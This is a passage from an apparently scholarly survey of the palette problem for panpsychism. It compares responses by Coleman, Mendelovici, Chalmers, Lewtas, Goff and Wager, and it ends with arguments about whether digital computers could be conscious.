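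This is a good reply to the argument from feel, but a more basic worry remains. Mihálik (2020), in *Panqualityism, Awareness and the Explanatory Gap*, agrees with Coleman about the feel but still finds a gap between having organised qualities in one's brain and being aware of them.

### What has changed since

Coleman now prefers a different account of how higher-order thoughts work. According to Closer to Truth's *Coleman's Panqualityism*, an online summary he verified in July 2026, such a thought quotes a quality rather than describing it. Just as a sentence can mention a word by containing it in quotation marks, a thought can present redness by containing the redness itself. This is meant to explain why we seem to be in direct contact with our qualities. Coleman also remains open to the possibility that awareness cannot be reduced to anything else, which would be a considerable change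 from his earlier view.

Rosenberg points out that, on the quotation account, part of a person's brain must literally be green when they look at grass. Coleman could accept this and say that a surgeon sees the brain as pinkish only because part of the surgeon's own brain is pink. Rosenberg finds that answer coherent but implausible, and prefers a version of panqualityism in which the grass itself is green and we become aware of the green by representing it. This version still faces the palette problem, because the particles in the grass would have to make up the green.

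Rosenberg also restates Mihálik's objection that it is unclear why containing a quality should make us aware of it, since the same thought contains much neural detail of which we are unaware. Quotation also makes it harder for Coleman to explain why we miss a quality's ingredients. If the thought contains the quality itself, rather than a low-resolution description that could leave things out, it should contain the ingredients too.

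Coleman's *A Panqualityist Manifesto* (2024) argues for panqualityism mainly from unconscious mental life. People can be angry all day without feeling it, and a migraine can last for days without hurting at every moment. Coleman argues that panpsychists cannot make sense of this, because a mental state made of conscious ingredients would itself have to be conscious. Panqualityists can say that the anger or pain is present, with its quality, but the person is unaware of it. This may be a good reason to prefer panqualityism to panpsychism, but the manifesto contains no new answer to the palette problem. The 2026 summary still relies on entanglement and the continuum.

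### Is combination everyone's problem?

Coleman argues that even if panqualityists made no progress on combination, they would be no worse off than physicalists. Physicalists also have to explain how qualities combine at some level, and they must also explain how qualities arise from matter that has none.

Mendelovici argues more broadly that everyone has to explain why a person who sees a red square experiences the red and the shape together, or why someone thinks that Lisa loves Sally rather than merely thinking of Lisa, of loving and of Sally. Everyone also has to explain how people acquire new qualities, as when a trainee wine taster gradually comes to experience oily or tannic tastes that are new but related to earlier ones. Mendelovici concludes that we are probably ignorant of some important facts about how experiences combine, and that panpsychists can reasonably appeal to this ignorance.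 Physicalists can't, Mendelovici argues, for much the same reason Roelofs gives.

The comparison is weakest for simple new qualities, which are what the palette problem is about. Mendelovici admits that these may be a special difficulty for panpsychists. The taster's new sensation comes after the old ones and need not consist of them. It might arise because the taster's brain has begun to use information in a new way. Mendelovici doubts that this could be the whole explanation, since different sets of qualities could stand in the same relations and serve the same functions. But even if that doubt is justified, physicalists do not have to say that red consists of simpler qualities. They can try to explain red and the taste of mint separately, each from the activity of neurons, without looking for a quality they share.

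## More basic qualities, qualities of wholes, and digital computers

Panpsychists can also propose a large palette, on which the qualities of particles already include red, the taste of mint and everything else that people experience. They then don't need to find a quality that red and mint share. Chalmers notes that a rich enough version might remove the need for blending. Panpsychists would still have to explain how a person comes to experience a quality that belongs to one of the particles in their body, which is the familiar problem about subjects.

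But on the Russellian view, physics has only a few roles for qualities to play. Chalmers points out that if each role has room for only one quality, all the others will be epiphenomenal, meaning that they exist but have no effects.

Most of the qualities we know would have no causal role. Suppose red is the quiddity of charge, and the painfulness of a burn has no such role. The painfulness then does nothing to move the hand away from the stove, and the person would complain of pain just the same without it. Panpsychists who adopted the Russellian view so that pain could have effects would lose that benefit.

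### Several qualities for one property

Chalmers credits Tom McClelland with suggesting that one physical property might have many quiddities. Charge could be red in one electron and minty in another. Both qualities would have effects, since each would play the causal role of charge in its own electron.

The drawback of having more basic qualities is a vast number of hidden laws. Any two electrons repel each other in the same way, so they must do so whatever their qualities. Suppose there are 1,000 possible qualities. That gives 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 pairings, counting pairs of the same quality. If the basic laws are about the qualities themselves, there is a law for each pairing, and all 500,500 laws happen to give the same force.

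A defender could replace these laws with a single law that any quality playing the role of charge repels any other. But then an electron would behave the same whether its quality were minty or painful, and it is hard to see how a burn could make us pull away because it hurts. The suggestion also conflicts with Woodward's point that particles of the same kind are interchangeable.

### Qualities outside physics

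Patrick Lewtas's version of the large palette drops the Russellian claim that microqualities are quiddities, so the number of physical properties no longer limits the number of microqualities. But microqualities then need some other way to have effects. If they don't move particles, they are epiphenomenal. If they do, the laws of physics are incomplete, and the correct laws would have to take account of every quality. Chalmers thinks this would tend to lead back to something like the Russellian view, with a far more complicated physics.

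Lewtas has a way to keep particles interchangeable, and Woodward describes two versions of it. In "choosing", every particle of a given type has a great many qualities at once, and the larger structure it belongs to determines which of them that structure experiences. In "collapse", every particle of the type has only a general quality, such as colour without any particular shade, and the structure turns it into a definite one, such as scarlet. Choosing would help with Lockwood's worry about why the smell of coffee has no colour, because the structure in the part of the brain responsible for smell would not choose one.

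The selection problem, as Woodward calls it, is how a structure could determine which basic qualities we experience. What we experience changes from moment to moment with the activity of large groups of neurons. When a neuron signals, gates open in its membrane, ions flow in, and chemicals cross the gap to the next cell. These events have little in common physically except that together they send a signal. Woodward argues that the brain would need a physical mechanism that responds to the overall pattern of signals by changing what the particles contribute to experience, and that no such mechanism exists.

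Woodward also applies this argument to small palettes, because blends too must change when experience changes. Roelofs may be in a slightly better position, because if qualities blend by default, the brain only has to keep some of them apart. On Lewtas's view, the brain must pick mint out of a particle that also has red, although the particle's physical properties are the same in either case.

### More properties from strings

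Coleman keeps the Russellian link and suggests that string vibrations could supply more physical properties. According to string theory, every particle is a tiny string, and electrons and quarks differ because their strings vibrate in different ways. A string can vibrate in infinitely many ways, so if each way had its own quality, there would be no shortage of qualities.

This relies on a theory that has no experimental support so far. Even if the theory is true, in most versions nearly all of the vibrations need far more energy than anything in a brain could supply. The particles we are made of correspond to a few of the lowest-energy vibrations, so most of the extra qualities would exist without ever occurring in us.

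A new vibration also might not bring a new quality. A vibration is a movement of the string, so one might expect it to rearrange whatever quality the string already has. That is why Lockwood could use the same theory to make the palette problem look worse.

### Joining subjects without adding qualities

The alternative is to leave particles with their few qualities and look for the rest in larger things. Phenomenal bonding, the relation that is supposed to join small subjects into a large one, looks as if it might help. Goff, in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, discusses seven subjects who each see one colour of the spectrum. We can conceive of these seven existing without an eighth who sees white. Goff concludes that the seven could not produce the eighth merely by existing, but that they might produce it if they stood in the right relation.

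He defines bonding as the relation in which subjects must stand to produce a further subject. He thinks we cannot grasp what this relation is like in itself. Physics describes relations only mathematically, and introspection acquaints each of us with just one subject, so we never experience two subjects as related.

The definition implies that there is an eighth subject, but not that it experiences white. In Goff's general formula, a subject with one experience, x, bears the relation to a subject with another, y, and this necessitates a third subject with an experience z. Here z can be something new, but Goff does not say how it depends on x and y. In a footnote, he treats the problem of quality as a challenge for working out the details of a particular view, and doubts that it could refute panpsychism outright.

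Chalmers allows that some bonding relation might produce new qualities, but finds it unclear how. Without an explanation, "bonding" is at most a name for whatever solves the palette problem.

### Laws that supply the missing qualities

Strong emergence avoids the palette problem completely. Suppose it is a basic law of nature that an experience of red appears whenever a brain is in a certain state. Then red doesn't consist of simpler qualities, so it doesn't matter how few basic qualities there are.

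Chalmers thinks this view has many of the disadvantages of dualism. It adds many basic things to the world. It also makes mental causation hard to explain, because an experience that does not consist in microexperiences cannot share in their effects. If events among the particles are enough to cause every bodily movement, the new experience either does nothing or causes what they already cause. If it changes what the particles do, the laws of physics must have exceptions.

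The laws would also have to contain all the variety that the particles lack. Because a law for red doesn't cover mint, there must be either separate laws for the different qualities or one general law that matches the whole range of brain states to the whole range of qualities. Basic laws have no further explanation, so we would simply have to accept the variety of experience.

In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Goff suggests that the problem with causation may be less serious than it seems. He takes up Hedda Hassel Mørch's point that we may have evidence that physical events have physical causes without having evidence that all the causes lie in the smallest parts. A conscious state could be a physical state of the whole brain and have effects that its parts alone do not have. But Goff also says that we would then expect conscious brains to follow new or modified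 laws, and that they don't seem to.

### Taking qualities from the universe

Cosmopsychism takes the universe to be the basic conscious entity, so it has to explain how our qualities come from the universe's experience. Wager (2020), in *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism*, calls this the quality derivation problem. Wager argues that the palette problem dissolves on this view, although the quality derivation problem at first looks harder because there is only one basic entity to draw on. Particles have trouble supplying our qualities because theirs are so primitive, but the quality of the universe may be much richer than any of ours, so red and mint could simply be parts of it.

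Taking something out of a rich experience does seem easier than building it from poor ones, but we need a reason to think that the universe's experience is rich in the right way. Wager also accepts the Russellian view, on which this experience underlies the physical properties of the universe. Physicists describe the universe with a fairly small number of fields. The strength of each field varies from place to place in very complicated patterns, but a complicated pattern need not contain many kinds of quality. A black-and-white photograph of a city contains no yellow, however detailed it is.

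Wager could reply that the universe's experience contains yellow, mint and pain anyway. But that would give the universe a large palette, and we would again have to ask what physical role each quality plays. Chalmers thinks the general problem of getting our experiences from the universe's is just as hard as the original combination problem.

Itay Shani, another cosmopsychist, holds that we depend less on the universe. As Wager explains the view, we get from the universe only the general features of having a perspective, not our particular outlook. This is meant to stop the universe's perspective from conflicting with ours. However, if red and mint belong to our particular outlook, they must come from somewhere other than the universe.

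### Goff's hybrid view

In Goff's hybrid cosmopsychism, basic laws bring new subjects into being (strong emergence), but these subjects take over qualities that already exist in the universe. Goff gives the example of a witch who passes her headaches to a stranger. The stranger then has the very same pain, not a copy of it. Similarly, a person takes over some of the experience located in the region of their brain.

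That experience would be far too detailed to be ours, since it corresponds to everything physical going on there. Goff therefore proposes that the laws "thin out" what we receive. Suppose someone sees a lake surrounded by trees, with birds overhead, and some of this experience moves to a second person. The first might be left seeing only the lake, while the second sees the trees and birds. In our case, we would receive only the aspects of the universe's experience whose structure matches the information that neuroscientists associate with consciousness.

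This is an ingenious answer to the problem about causation. The qualities have the same effects whether the universe or a person has them, so we should not expect conscious brains to break the laws of physics.

This does not solve the palette problem, which Goff does not discuss in the paper. He starts with the universe because, he argues, a person who took over the qualities of separate particles would have only a structureless collection of "pinpricks" of consciousness. But thinning can only remove things, so the universe's experience must already include all the qualities we know, just as the second person sees birds only because there were birds in the original scene. Goff does not ask why the universe's experience should include them all.

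Selecting by structure does not help either. It might give us an experience that varies in three ways, as colours do in hue, saturation and brightness, but something other than colour might vary in three ways too. The same physical fields run through the parts of the brain responsible for sight and hearing. If a field has the same kind of quality everywhere, thinning leaves the same kind in both places, and Lockwood's question of why a flash is so unlike a sound remains unanswered. Goff could say that the universe's experience differs between the two places in ways that physics does not reveal. There would then be more qualities than physical roles, which is the problem with a large palette.

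### What a digital computer has to work with

If qualities belong to physical properties, a machine's physical workings might affect what it could experience. Panpsychism does not by itself imply that computers are conscious. Robert Long explains in *What does panpsychism entail about AI consciousness?* that panpsychists can hold that the particles in a table are conscious without holding that the table is. They still need to say which collections of particles have an experience as a whole, and physicalists and dualists face a similar question.

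Arvan and Maley (2022), in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness*, argue that constitutive panpsychism may even count against consciousness in digital computers. Their argument depends on how devices represent numbers. An analog device represents a larger number by a larger physical magnitude, such as the height of the liquid in a thermometer. A digital computer represents 436 as 110110100, using nine circuit elements, each at five volts for a 1 or zero volts for a 0. The voltages do not grow with the number. Five elements are at five volts for 436, but six are for 435, which is 110110011.

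Brains seem to be at least partly analog. Neurons in the inner ear fire faster as a sound gets louder, and our experience gets louder too. Arvan and Maley infer that, if constitutive panpsychism is true, brains produce coherent experiences by varying the physical magnitudes to which qualities belong. A digital computer has only two levels. Suppose five volts carries red and zero volts carries green. A computer processing a picture of a banana would then have a jumble of red and green, or a flicker between them, even if it described the banana perfectly. Arvan and Maley compare this to the static on an old television.

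They argue that more voltage levels would not solve the problem. A decimal computer could represent 828 with eight volts, two volts and eight volts, but the two eights would have the same quality even though one stands for 800 and the other for 8.

A reply, *Non-analogical panpsychism*, argues that whether something is analog depends partly on its user. A being with sharper perception than ours might regard humans as non-analog, yet our experience would be the same. This may be a fair point about the word "analog", but the voltage in a circuit does not depend on who is looking, and Arvan and Maley could restate their argument in terms of voltages. *Algorithmic AI Consciousness* (Kimpton-Nye, 2025) argues instead that what current AI systems are disposed to do can realise qualities of experience, so running algorithms is no obstacle to consciousness.

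A more serious difficulty comes from the combination problem, which Arvan and Maley set aside. Five volts is not a basic physical property. A circuit at five volts contains a huge number of electrons, each with the same charge as an electron in a brain. A neuron's firing rate is a pattern of events over time, and its electrons gain no charge when it fires faster. If a faster rate can make a sound seem louder, some of the variety in our experience must come from how small events are arranged, as small-palette views say. The signals in a computer are also arranged in complicated patterns, so having only two voltages does not show that its experience would be static.

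The microqualities might still be arranged in the wrong way. Arvan and Maley point out that the same digital program can run on different voltages, or even on gears, and a panpsychist could expect these machines to differ in what they experience, if they experience anything. We then couldn't work out what a machine experiences from its program alone. We would also need to know which arrangements of microqualities produce which experiences, and neither Roelofs nor Coleman has worked this out even for the brain.
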